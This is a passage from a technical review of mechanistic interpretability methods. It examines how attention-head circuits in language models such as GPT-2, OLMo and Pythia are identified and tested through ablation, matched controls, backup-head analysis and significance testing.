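where $F$ is the score of 6 minus the score of 7. Suppose $F$ is −2 on the off-by-one prompt and 6 on the ordinary one. If patching a head raises $F$ from −2 to 0, then $r$ is −25%. A value of −100% would mean that the model had completely returned to ordinary addition.

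Ten of the model's 672 heads affected the output directly by more than 2%. Ye and colleagues then looked at the attention patterns of these heads and divided them into two groups. They patched into the values of one group to find the heads that write to it, which gave a third group. Only then did they name the groups:

| Group | Heads | Attends from → to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 8 | each example's answer → the "=" before it | notes that the answer isn't the expected one |
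| Function induction | 6 | the last "=" → the answers in the examples | brings "add one" to the new problem |
| Consolidation | 4 | each token → itself and the first token | combines information for the output |

As in ordinary induction, previous-token heads write information that later heads retrieve. But in the circuit that Ye and colleagues found, this information enters the later heads through their values, whereas in the two-head induction circuit it enters through the keys. Someone who had started with the labels "previous-token" and "induction" would probably have looked for K-composition and could have missed this connection. A screen on repeated random tokens might also have missed the function induction heads, since they don't have to copy the tokens they attend to.

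Replacing the output of the six function induction heads with their output on the ordinary prompt reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect, which is strong evidence that the function induction heads matter. The roles of the other two groups are more speculative, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

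Their next experiment shows that merging a family into one node can hide differences between its heads. They added each head's output to a simple prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=", and measured how the scores of the ten digits changed. For an input $x$, head 39.7 raised the score of $x+1$, while head 32.1 raised the scores of all digits above $x$. Of two other heads that had been too weak to pass the 2% threshold, one lowered the score of $x$ and the other lowered the score of $x-1$. None of these heads adds one by itself, but the six selected heads and three weaker ones do so together. The label "add one" therefore fits the group but not its individual heads, and pruning the node to its strongest head would lose part of the function.

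Starting from connections also has drawbacks. Each step needs a known behaviour and a suitable altered prompt, and the names still depend on how someone interprets the attention patterns. The two approaches work best together because clustering can suggest which families exist, and tracing backwards from the output can show whether the behaviour needs them and which inputs they use.

### Grouping features instead of heads

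Researchers who work with features rather than heads face the same merging problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose features are easier to interpret, and graph how the features active on one prompt affect each other and the output. They then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, so several features that respond to Texas in slightly different contexts could become one "Texas" supernode.

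The substitute is imperfect, so the graph also contains error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. Two scores measure how much these errors matter. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with more weight on those that affect the output more.

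Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is higher, (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8 ≈ 0.67, because it also counts paths that are only partly explained.

A circuit of heads has no such error nodes, since the heads are parts of the original model. A supernode can be much more specific than a family of heads, though, because one head may do several unrelated jobs. But neither score depends on how the features are grouped, so a high score isn't evidence for the supernodes, just as the 85% threshold isn't evidence for the protein families. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the heads attended there, which requires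 another method, such as the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues.

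## Designing the causal test

A candidate circuit makes four separate claims, and each needs its own experiment.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The heads are necessary | Ablate them together, and compare with matched random heads | The behaviour survives, or random heads do as much damage |
| The heads are sufficient | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
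| Every head contributes | Remove each head from the circuit, alone and along with others | Removing it never makes a difference |
| The connections carry what the account says | Change what passes along one link, and predict the effect | The reader doesn't respond, or responds differently |

Researchers most often ablate the whole group, which tests only the first claim. If only four heads in a group of ten produce the behaviour, ablating all ten still destroys it, so the test can't show that the other six contribute nothing. It also gives no evidence that the heads are connected, which is why Xu's five heads in OLMo 1B could pass it even though they are all in the same layer.

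### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement can change the result. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over some reference texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text.

To compare ablation methods, we can write a head's output as $\mu + \delta(x)$, where $\mu$ is its average and $\delta(x)$ is the part that varies with the text. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Later components may depend on $\mu$ as a constant, so zero ablation can do damage unrelated to any information the head was passing on. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) similarly notes that we have no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Resample ablation keeps the output realistic but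 can add evidence for a wrong answer as well as remove evidence for the right one.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs in a single fact. If a component's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing $a$ with $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}$$

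The dose multiplies an activation's distance from the midpoint of its true and false values, so a dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps one activation for the other. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the activation past the false statement's value, and +2 on the false one, which doubles its normal signal. Replacing the activation with an overall mean of 2 gives a dose of 0 on both. But for another pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the same mean gives doses of −5 and +5, so mean ablation is neutral only on average.

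The choice of ablation type doesn't always matter. Ye and colleagues got the same result with all three types when they removed the function induction heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five most important heads for school maths problems from Llama-3.1 8B reduced performance by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads reduced it by about 6%.

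In other cases, the conclusion depends on the ablation method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits worked slightly better on the band of inputs they came from. This advantage was significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and there was no advantage under zero ablation.

For a task with a natural altered text, resample ablation is probably the best default, with mean ablation as a check. General benchmarks often have no suitable altered text. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation on such benchmarks because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

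### Ablating before the output projection

A simple coding error can invalidate the whole experiment. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, $z_h$. The model joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by the output matrix, which is the same as computing

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

To remove head $h$, the code has to set $z_h$ to zero before this multiplication. The result also has 768 numbers, so code that zeroes a block of 64 afterwards runs without an error. But that block contains contributions from all 12 heads, and most of head $h$'s contribution lies outside it.

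*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) found this mistake in an existing implementation and measured its consequences on a copying task. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the faulty code barely correlated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The effects were also nearly uncorrelated in DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family (r = 0.001).

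Comparing the attention block's output before and after the ablation reveals the error. Removing one head should change the output by exactly $-W_O^{(h)} z_h$, which alters nearly all of its 768 numbers. If only 64 change, the code is wrong.

### Metrics and held-out data

In Huang's copying task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must predict the fourth. GPT-2 small is right 99.5% of the time, so removing a head can make it much less confident without changing its top prediction. On simple addition it is right 0% of the time, so accuracy can't fall. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

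Choosing heads and testing them on the same texts exaggerates their importance, because the top five of 144 noisy measurements rank highest partly by luck. Huang chose the heads on 100 texts and tested them on another 100. The chosen heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of natural log probability) on the new texts, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers.

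This is strong evidence that the five heads matter for the task, but not that they form an induction circuit. Three are in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11, and none is among the five induction heads that Wang identified in GPT-2 small. They may do something basic that many tasks need. To test this, Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on addition. The difference was larger than for most random sets, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078), and the result was weaker in a planned repeat with more texts (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, however, the selected heads did affect copying more specifically (p = 0.001).

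### Matched controls and the layer ceiling

Removing any five heads may do some damage, and removing heads from early layers often does more. A matched random control therefore has the same number of heads in each layer as the candidate, but none of the candidate's heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* also measures the damage from removing every head in those layers, as a ceiling. The table shows Xu's results for four heads in the 51-million-parameter model that recalls a code word.

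| Heads removed from layer 0 | Accuracy on the code word | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Four candidate heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four matched control heads | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four candidate heads does 97% as much damage to the task as removing every head in the layer. It raises the loss on ordinary text only about as much as removing the control heads does, so the effect is fairly specific to the task. The damage from removing the whole layer serves as a ceiling, but it should be read alongside the loss on ordinary text, because a model that has lost an entire layer of heads may fail at almost anything.

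The ceiling can also be exceeded, because some heads evidently lower accuracy. On a harder version of the task, with a longer gap before the question, removing the four control heads raised accuracy from 0.221 to 0.340. Removing all the heads can therefore do less damage than removing a well-chosen few.

Researchers can match controls on more than size and layer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the indirect-object name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Such controls are useful for claims about what a set of heads does, but they can't test whether ablating the set does unusual damage, because they were chosen to do similar damage.

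### How many controls a test needs

Suppose a researcher ablates the candidate and $B$ random control sets, and $k$ of the controls do at least as much damage as the candidate. The one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If the candidate were just another random set, it would be as likely as any of the $B$ controls to do the most damage. With five controls, it would come first by chance one time in six, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, however large the damage. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

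Some layers don't contain enough heads for this. If all five candidate heads are in one 12-head layer, the other seven form only 21 different sets of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/22. The number of possible sets grows quickly when the candidates span several layers. Huang's five heads have 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 possible matched sets, from which Huang drew 1,000.

Huang computed each control set's value by averaging the effects of removing its heads one at a time. This takes no extra runs and is a fair comparison for the candidates' average single-head effect, but supporting a claim about a group requires removing the heads of each control set together.

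With only five controls, a z-score can make the evidence look far more conclusive than it is. The z-score divides the distance between the candidate and the controls' mean by the controls' standard deviation, which is hard to estimate from five values. Suppose the candidate lowers accuracy by 0.30 and the controls lower it by 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.007, so the z-score is 38. If a sixth control lowers accuracy by 0.15, the z-score falls to 5, although the candidate still lowers accuracy by twice as much as the most damaging control.

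Even if the damage from random sets is normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five controls will be less than half the true value about 9% of the time, which more than doubles the z-score. Once we allow for this uncertainty, a z-score of 3 from five controls corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.026, rather than the usual 0.0013. This correction depends on the damage being normally distributed, which five values can't confirm. It is better to run more controls and report all their values.

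### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can also make an important head look unimportant, because later components can compensate for its removal and restore part of the behaviour. This is called self-repair. A backup head contributes little in the normal model but much more when another head is missing.

Consider an invented model in which only heads A and B affect the task:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss compared with the intact model |
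|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Heads A and B together account for most of the behaviour, but removing one head at a time suggests that A hardly matters and B doesn't matter at all. A researcher therefore has to remove heads together if they might substitute for each other.

The name movers in GPT-2 small behave like A. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Xu's four code-word heads show the same pattern. Removing each one individually lowers accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, for a total of 0.37, but removing all four together lowers it by 0.69.

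To test whether the backups compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Normalisation can also cause some self-repair, because removing a head's output may shrink the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what remains. But when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale fixed, the backups' ablation effects still grew by about 80% as much as when it could change, so normalisation explains only a small part of the compensation.

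Conditional co-ablation, a method for finding unknown backup heads, measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the normal model and once with the main heads already removed. It then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the normal model. The result depended on removing the right heads, since removing the matched sets of three instead gave 40%. The evidence is much weaker for other mechanisms, where the average rank correlation between this growth and the repair a head provided was only 0.12 over 12 tests.

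Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something fails, but Ahmad and colleagues dispute this. They argue that most such components follow one fixed rule whether or not anyone intervenes:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the right answer, and $\lambda$ is the dose applied to an earlier component. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the earlier signal. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing in the normal model ($\lambda = 1$), so it looks idle. When an ablation removes the signal ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes 1, even though no new mechanism has switched on.

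Ahmad and colleagues found reliable slopes for 68 of the 81 components they tested in four models, and lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at two others fairly well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is a plausible explanation for much of self-repair, but the other three heads didn't fit, and the main experiments used a single true-or-false task. Either way, removing one head can't show how much the model depends on it, so researchers still need to ablate substitutes together.

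### Redundancy and synergy between roles

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measured how pairs of heads in the indirect-object circuit affect each other. They took ten heads and tested all 1,024 subsets, mean-ablating the heads left out of each. Let $G_i(C)$ be the rise in the logit difference when head $i$ joins the active heads in $C$. For heads $i$ and $j$, they calculated

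$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = G_i(C \cup \{j\}) - G_i(C)$$

A positive value means synergy, where each head helps more if the other is present, and a negative value means redundancy, where each helps less. In the invented example, with neither head in $C$, adding A raises the logit difference by 0.2 if B is present and by 2.5 if it isn't, so the value is 0.2 − 2.5 = −2.3, which is strong redundancy.

The table gives averages over the pairs in each group, with synergy first and redundancy second. The last column comes from a larger analysis of 26 heads.

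| Roles | 10 heads | 26 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two name movers | 0.272 / 0.165 | 0.203 / 0.236 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 / 0.039 | 0.148 / 0.158 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 0.203 / 0.166 | 0.419 / 0.110 |
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 / 0.003 | 0.475 / 0.045 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 0.266 / 0.000 | 0.204 / 0.146 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 / 0.226 | 0.198 / 0.244 |
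| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 / 0.000 | 0.156 / 0.060 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but their ten-head figures show more synergy than redundancy for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. With 26 heads, synergy and redundancy are nearly equal. Two heads with the same role are therefore not necessarily substitutes.

The results between roles fit the known circuit better. Induction and S-inhibition heads are consecutive steps on one path, and they show the strongest synergy in both analyses. Duplicate-token and induction heads supply the S-inhibition heads with the same information by different routes, and in the ten-head analysis they are purely redundant.

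These numbers are less precise than they look. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues report the largest synergy and the largest redundancy over all choices of $C$, not the average, so one pair can score highly on both. The 26-head analysis has about 17 million possible choices of $C$ per pair, so it presumably uses only a sample of them. Its list of heads also differs from the original circuit's by three.

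### Sufficiency and minimality

To test sufficiency, a researcher keeps the circuit and ablates the rest of the model. The test is much easier to pass if it disables heads but leaves all connections between the remaining components open. In the larger models studied in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when the researchers zeroed whole components outside the circuit, but at most 0.5% when they also cut the connections outside it.

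The threshold for success also matters. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) look for a minimum sufficient head circuit, the smallest set $H$ from which any $K$ heads can restore performance after all of $H$ is removed. They used $K = 10$ on Gemma-9B and measured performance by how well a simple classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final representation. Ten heads passed if they restored a quarter of the lost performance.

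For checking sums, the classifier's accuracy was 0.99 normally and 0.55 with the critical layers removed. To count as "sufficient", a circuit had to recover a quarter of the lost accuracy, so the threshold was 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.44 = 0.66. Guessing would give 0.50, and the rest of the model was also running. Reaching the threshold shows that the heads help, but most readers would expect a "sufficient" circuit to do much more.

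A set of heads can also be sufficient for a task without being necessary for it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that keeping only a comparison set of heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model preserved much of the model's accuracy, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. This can happen because heads outside the set do the same job, or because disabling those heads also removes interference.

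A sufficient circuit may still omit backup heads. In the invented model, head A alone gives the full logit difference of 3.0, so the circuit {A} passes the sufficiency test. Wang and colleagues test completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the effects. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 2.5 in the circuit but only 0.2 in the full model, a gap of 2.3, so the circuit is incomplete. For the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues found a gap of 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the eight heads their method ranked highest to the circuit without backups reduced its gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50.

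Minimality is the claim that every head contributes. Testing it by removing one head at a time would wrongly exclude B, so Wang and colleagues look for some set $K$ of other circuit heads that makes head $v$ matter:

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

Here $F$ is the logit difference with only the given heads active. For B in the circuit {A, B}, choosing $K$ = {A} gives a score of 2.3. With enough choices of $K$, even an irrelevant head may score fairly high by chance, so the researcher should run the same search for random heads from outside the circuit.

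### Testing a single connection

Path patching can show that a later head depends on an earlier one. To show what information passes between them, the researcher has to change that information and predict the result. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs its tests in a sensible order on a 16-head model that classifies sprays of particles. It shortlists heads by zero ablation, finds the links between them by path patching, and only then checks whether the circuit is minimal and compares it with random baselines.

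For the induction candidate in GPT-2 small, the link from head 4.11 to the keys of the induction heads should carry the identity of the previous token. In a text of the form "A B … C D … A", 4.11 normally writes information about C at the position of D. The researcher can replace this output with the one from a run in which A came before D, changing only what the induction heads' keys receive. If the account is right, these heads should now attend from the last A to D as well as to B, and the model's score for D as the next token should rise.

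This gives stronger evidence than deleting the trace, because many kinds of damage could stop a head from attending to B, but few would direct it to D. Two controls make the test more specific. Passing the same change to the induction heads' queries should have little effect, and so should patching another layer-4 head in the same way.

### A checklist for a reported circuit

1. Does each claim of necessity, sufficiency, minimality or connection have its own test?
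2. What replaced the ablated outputs, and does another replacement give the same result?
3. Did the code remove each head before the output projection?
4. Can the metric still move in both directions, or is it near its floor or ceiling?
5. Did the researchers choose the heads on one set of texts and test them on another?
6. Did they use at least 19 control sets, matched for size and layer, and ablate each set as a group?
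7. How close does the damage come to the all-heads-in-layer ceiling, and how much do other tasks suffer?
8. Did they look for backups and remove them together with the main heads?
9. In the sufficiency test, which parts of the model stayed on, and how much of the behaviour had to survive?
10. Does every head make a difference in some combination, and more of one than a random head would?
11. For the main connections, did they predict the effect of changing the content and then observe it?

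## How much the assembled circuits have been shown to matter

In four recent papers, researchers found groups of heads by clustering, screening or tracing, then removed the groups and measured the effect on the models. The results show fairly convincingly that some of these groups matter, mostly for copying repeated text. They provide much less evidence that the heads in a group are connected as a circuit diagram would suggest, because most of the tests only removed whole groups.

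### Five clusters of co-active heads

Xu clustered heads by co-activation and tested one cluster in each of five cases. Two cases used the synthetic "A B … A" text from the induction screen, and three used natural text. Xu zero-ablated each cluster's heads, then did the same with five random groups of the same size. The table's control figures are the mean and standard deviation over those five groups. The target logit is the model's score for the correct next token before the softmax.

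| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Controls' change in loss | Accuracy | Target logit | z-scores (loss, accuracy, logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.0% → 0.25% | 2.56 → 0.99 | 1.8, −2.0, −2.7 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | – | 1.81 → 1.17 | 2.1, −1.2, −2.1 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 27.8% → 10.4% | 11.44 → 6.56 | 36.4, −50.6, −50.9 |
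| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 27.9% → 21.1% | 12.19 → 9.19 | 2.0, −9.9, −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | down 1.7 points | down 1.52 | −5.6, −0.2, −3.0 |

The last row covers the 637 texts on which Xu found the OLMoE cluster.

A group passes Xu's test if removing it raises the loss and lowers both accuracy and the target logit, and if at least one of these effects is more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the controls' mean. At most one of the five controls may raise the loss as much. The four groups in the dense models pass, although Xu calls the 25-head group a weak pass. The OLMoE group fails.

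### A task that the models barely do

The synthetic results are hard to interpret because the models perform so badly, even with no heads removed, that the counts being compared are very small. OLMo 1B normally predicts the right token in 20 of the 2,000 texts (1%). Removing the five heads reduces this to five texts, and removing all 16 heads in the layer reduces it to 12.

The loss uses all 2,000 texts, but it is already 9.47 for the intact model. Xu drew A and B from a list of 9,900 tokens, and guessing evenly among them would give a loss of $\ln 9{,}900 \approx 9.20$, slightly better than the intact model's average. Much of the rise to 11.33 may therefore reflect general disruption rather than damage to a copying mechanism.

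The low baseline probably comes from the task rather than a lack of ability. Wang found that when a whole passage of random tokens repeats, Pythia 2.8B has a loss of only 0.41 on the second copy. A single repeated token after random filler is weak evidence that more copying will follow, so longer repeats would have made a better test.

Five controls are also too few for z-scores this low to be strong evidence. Once we correct for the small number of controls, the loss z-score of 1.8 for OLMo 1B corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.09. The best synthetic result, the target logit in the same model, corresponds to about 0.035. Xu writes that every passing group had at least one z-score above 5 in absolute value, but neither synthetic case reached 3.

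The controls for the 25-head group are even weaker. The seven layers contain 56 heads, so each control set contains 25 of the 31 heads outside the group. Any two control sets must share at least 19 heads, so the five sets are much less informative than five independent comparisons.

In OLMo 1B, removing the five heads raises the loss slightly more than removing the entire layer (+1.85 compared with +1.78). Xu concludes that the other 11 heads either contribute almost nothing or are redundant with the five. The controls favour redundancy, because removing sets of five heads drawn from those 11 raised the loss by 0.60 on average. Xu didn't test whether each of the five heads contributes, so the group may not be minimal.

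### The layers of the natural-text controls

The z-score of 36 mostly reflects how similar the controls were to one another. Removing the ten heads raised the loss by 1.44, less than in the synthetic test on the same model, but the controls' standard deviation was 16 times smaller, which made the z-score 20 times larger. Xu points out that the larger z-score shouldn't be read as a stronger causal effect.

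The choice of controls is a more serious problem. In the synthetic tests, Xu drew them from the same layers as the cluster. For natural text, the protocol draws them from all heads outside the cluster, and Xu mentions no layer matching. OLMo 1B has 246 heads outside the ten-head group, and only 22 of them are in the first two layers, so a control set contains, on average, fewer than one head from those layers. For the nine-head group in Pythia 1B, the average is fewer than two heads from layers 0–3.

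Removing early heads often does more damage because everything later depends on them. In the synthetic test on OLMo 1B, removing random heads from layer 0 raised the loss by 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.69. If layer-matched controls behaved the same way on natural text, the z-score would fall from 36 to about 1.2. The texts and group sizes differ, so this only illustrates how much the result could depend on the controls. Xu's test shows that these early heads matter more than average heads, but not that they matter more than other early heads.

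The tests are more convincing together than separately. Ablating each of the four dense groups raised the loss more than ablating any of its five controls. A random group would do this one time in six. Two of the groups had layer-matched controls, and the chance that two random groups would both do this is 1 in 36. This is moderate evidence that co-activation clustering can find heads that matter more than their neighbours.

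Xu also formed and tested each cluster on the same texts, so it is unclear whether a cluster would matter as much on new text of the same kind. This is less of a problem than if Xu had chosen heads by their effect on performance, because the clustering uses only attention. Xu could have formed the clusters on half the texts and tested them on the other half without extra computation.

### A large fall in the target logit

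For Pythia 1B on natural text, the target logit, accuracy and loss give conflicting results. Removing the heads lowered the target logit by 3.00, the largest effect in the study by z-score, but barely changed the loss. Xu attributes the difference to later layers partly reconstructing what the removed heads supplied, and recommends the target logit as the main measure.

There is a simpler explanation. If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, the loss on one text is

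$$\ell = \log\sum_v e^{z_v} - z_{\text{target}}$$

The average loss rose by 0.05 while the target logit fell by 3.00, so the first term of the loss, the log-sum-exp of all the logits, must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens therefore fell by nearly as much as the logit of the correct one. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so most of the drop had no effect on the model's predictions, and no later layer had to reconstruct anything.

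The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is much better evidence that the nine heads matter. The gap between the correct token's logit and those of its competitors, or the correct token's log probability, is a more sensitive measure than accuracy. The correct token's raw logit is a poor measure on its own.

### A cluster whose removal helps

The OLMoE cluster of 22 heads came from the group of similarly routed texts that had beaten Xu's random-partition null. Removing these heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the other 1,363. Removing random groups of heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. If the cluster carried out a function specific to the first group of texts, removing it should have raised the loss most on those texts.

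The accuracy figures don't fully support Xu's suggestion that the heads mainly add noise and that the model would be better off without them. Accuracy, meaning how often the model's top prediction was right, fell by 1.7 percentage points on the first group of texts and rose by 1.2 points on the others, for an average gain of about 0.3 points.

Removing the heads may have made the model less confident. On the second group of texts, its normal loss of 7.65 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.05% for the correct token. A model this confident in wrong tokens can lower its loss by spreading its predictions more evenly, without getting better at predicting the correct token. This would also explain why removing random heads lowered the loss in all three natural-text cases.

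Either way, the cluster fails as a candidate circuit. This is one of the paper's most useful results because it shows that a group of heads can stand out statistically without any evidence that it performs a function. However, Xu tested only one cluster in one mixture-of-experts model, and grouping the texts differently might produce clusters that pass.

### The induction community in GPT-2 small

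Wang's ablation in GPT-2 small is the strongest result for a group found without choosing a behaviour first. The group is the 30-head community from the graph of weight-based connections. Wang gave the model blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and measured the copying gain:

$$G = \text{average loss on the first block} - \text{average loss on the copy}$$

Normally the losses are 12.61 and 0.21, so the gain is 12.40 nats. Wang used mean ablation and compared each set of heads with five random sets matched by layer.

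| Heads removed | Gain removed | Rise in loss on natural text | Gain removed by controls: median (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 | 0.5% (1.4%) |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.03 | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 0.21 | 5.6% (36.1%) |
| 4.11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 0.31 | 2.8% (3.5%) |
| All 30 heads | 94.7% | 0.51 | 1.9% (4.9%) |

The gap between 94.7% and 4.9% is far too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of controls. But one control set for the 24 other heads removed 36.1% of the gain, though the median for those controls was 5.6%. Random sets can occasionally have a large effect, so more than five sets would have been better here too.

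Removing the five induction heads alone eliminates 60.8%, so removing any group that contains them would do considerable damage. The result for the 25 heads without an induction label is more informative. Removing them eliminates 72.9%, compared with 2.8% for matched random heads. Most of this effect depends on removing head 4.11 together with the other 24. Removing 4.11 alone has almost no effect and removing the other 24 has a modest one, so some of the 24 must be able to compensate for the loss of 4.11.

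These substitutes are probably other previous-token heads, since the induction heads need information about the previous token. Wang could check this by removing head 4.11 together with each of the other heads in turn, which would also show how many of the 24 matter. Wang interprets the whole remainder as redundant machinery for induction, but one or two backups for 4.11 could account for most of the effect.

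Wang ablated only this community, because its function was already known. The other four communities in GPT-2 small may or may not correspond to functions, so one success doesn't show how often the method works. Wang also didn't cut any individual links. Replacing a head's output affects everything that reads from it, including MLPs, so even the result for head 4.11 doesn't show that the head matters because of what it sends to the induction heads.

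### The same ablation in five other models

Wang repeated the procedure in five more models, each time removing the community with the most induction heads. The table gives the share of the copying gain lost in each case. "Any layer" means the heads were chosen at random from outside the community, without matching by layer.

| Model | Community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Controls, same layers | Controls, any layer |
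|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The result replicates clearly in GPT-2 medium and reasonably well in Pythia 160M, although the Pythia community contains only three of the model's five strongest induction heads. GPT-Neo provides no evidence, because removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing the community. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, the effect isn't specific to copying, because removing the community also severely damaged the model in general, raising its loss on natural text by 4.8 nats.

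Pythia 2.8B is harder to judge because the community contains more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, leaving too few other heads for a proper layer-matched control. Of the 443 heads in each control set, 222 came from the community itself, which explains the 90.5%.

In the other control for Pythia 2.8B, removing 443 of the 581 heads outside the community, or about three-quarters of them, reduced the copying gain by only 2.9%. This comes close to showing that the community's heads are sufficient for copying when the MLPs are left running, although Wang didn't remove all the outside heads. But the community contains 43% of the model's heads, so it is still far from a circuit that anyone could describe.

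Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the gain by less than 5% in GPT-2 medium and large. A high induction score identifies heads that can copy, but it doesn't show that the model depends on them, since other heads in these models can evidently take over.

### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

Wang also intervened on directions in the residual stream that heads might use to communicate. For each direction, Wang added up how strongly the heads' matrices and the embeddings read from or write to it. Among the ten directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two that carried the most information about position compared with token identity, and deleted them from the stream before every layer and before the output.

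In GPT-2 small, this deletion removed 92.3% of the copying gain, compared with 0.2% for deleting two random directions, and raised the loss on natural text by 1.6 nats. It also removed 82–96% of the gain in five other models, but in the three Pythia models it raised the loss on natural text by 8–10 nats. A model that damaged can hardly do anything, so its failure to copy isn't very informative.

The GPT-2 results suggest that copying depends on a few shared directions, but they don't show which heads communicate along those directions, because the deletion affects every component at once.

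### Small sets of screened induction heads

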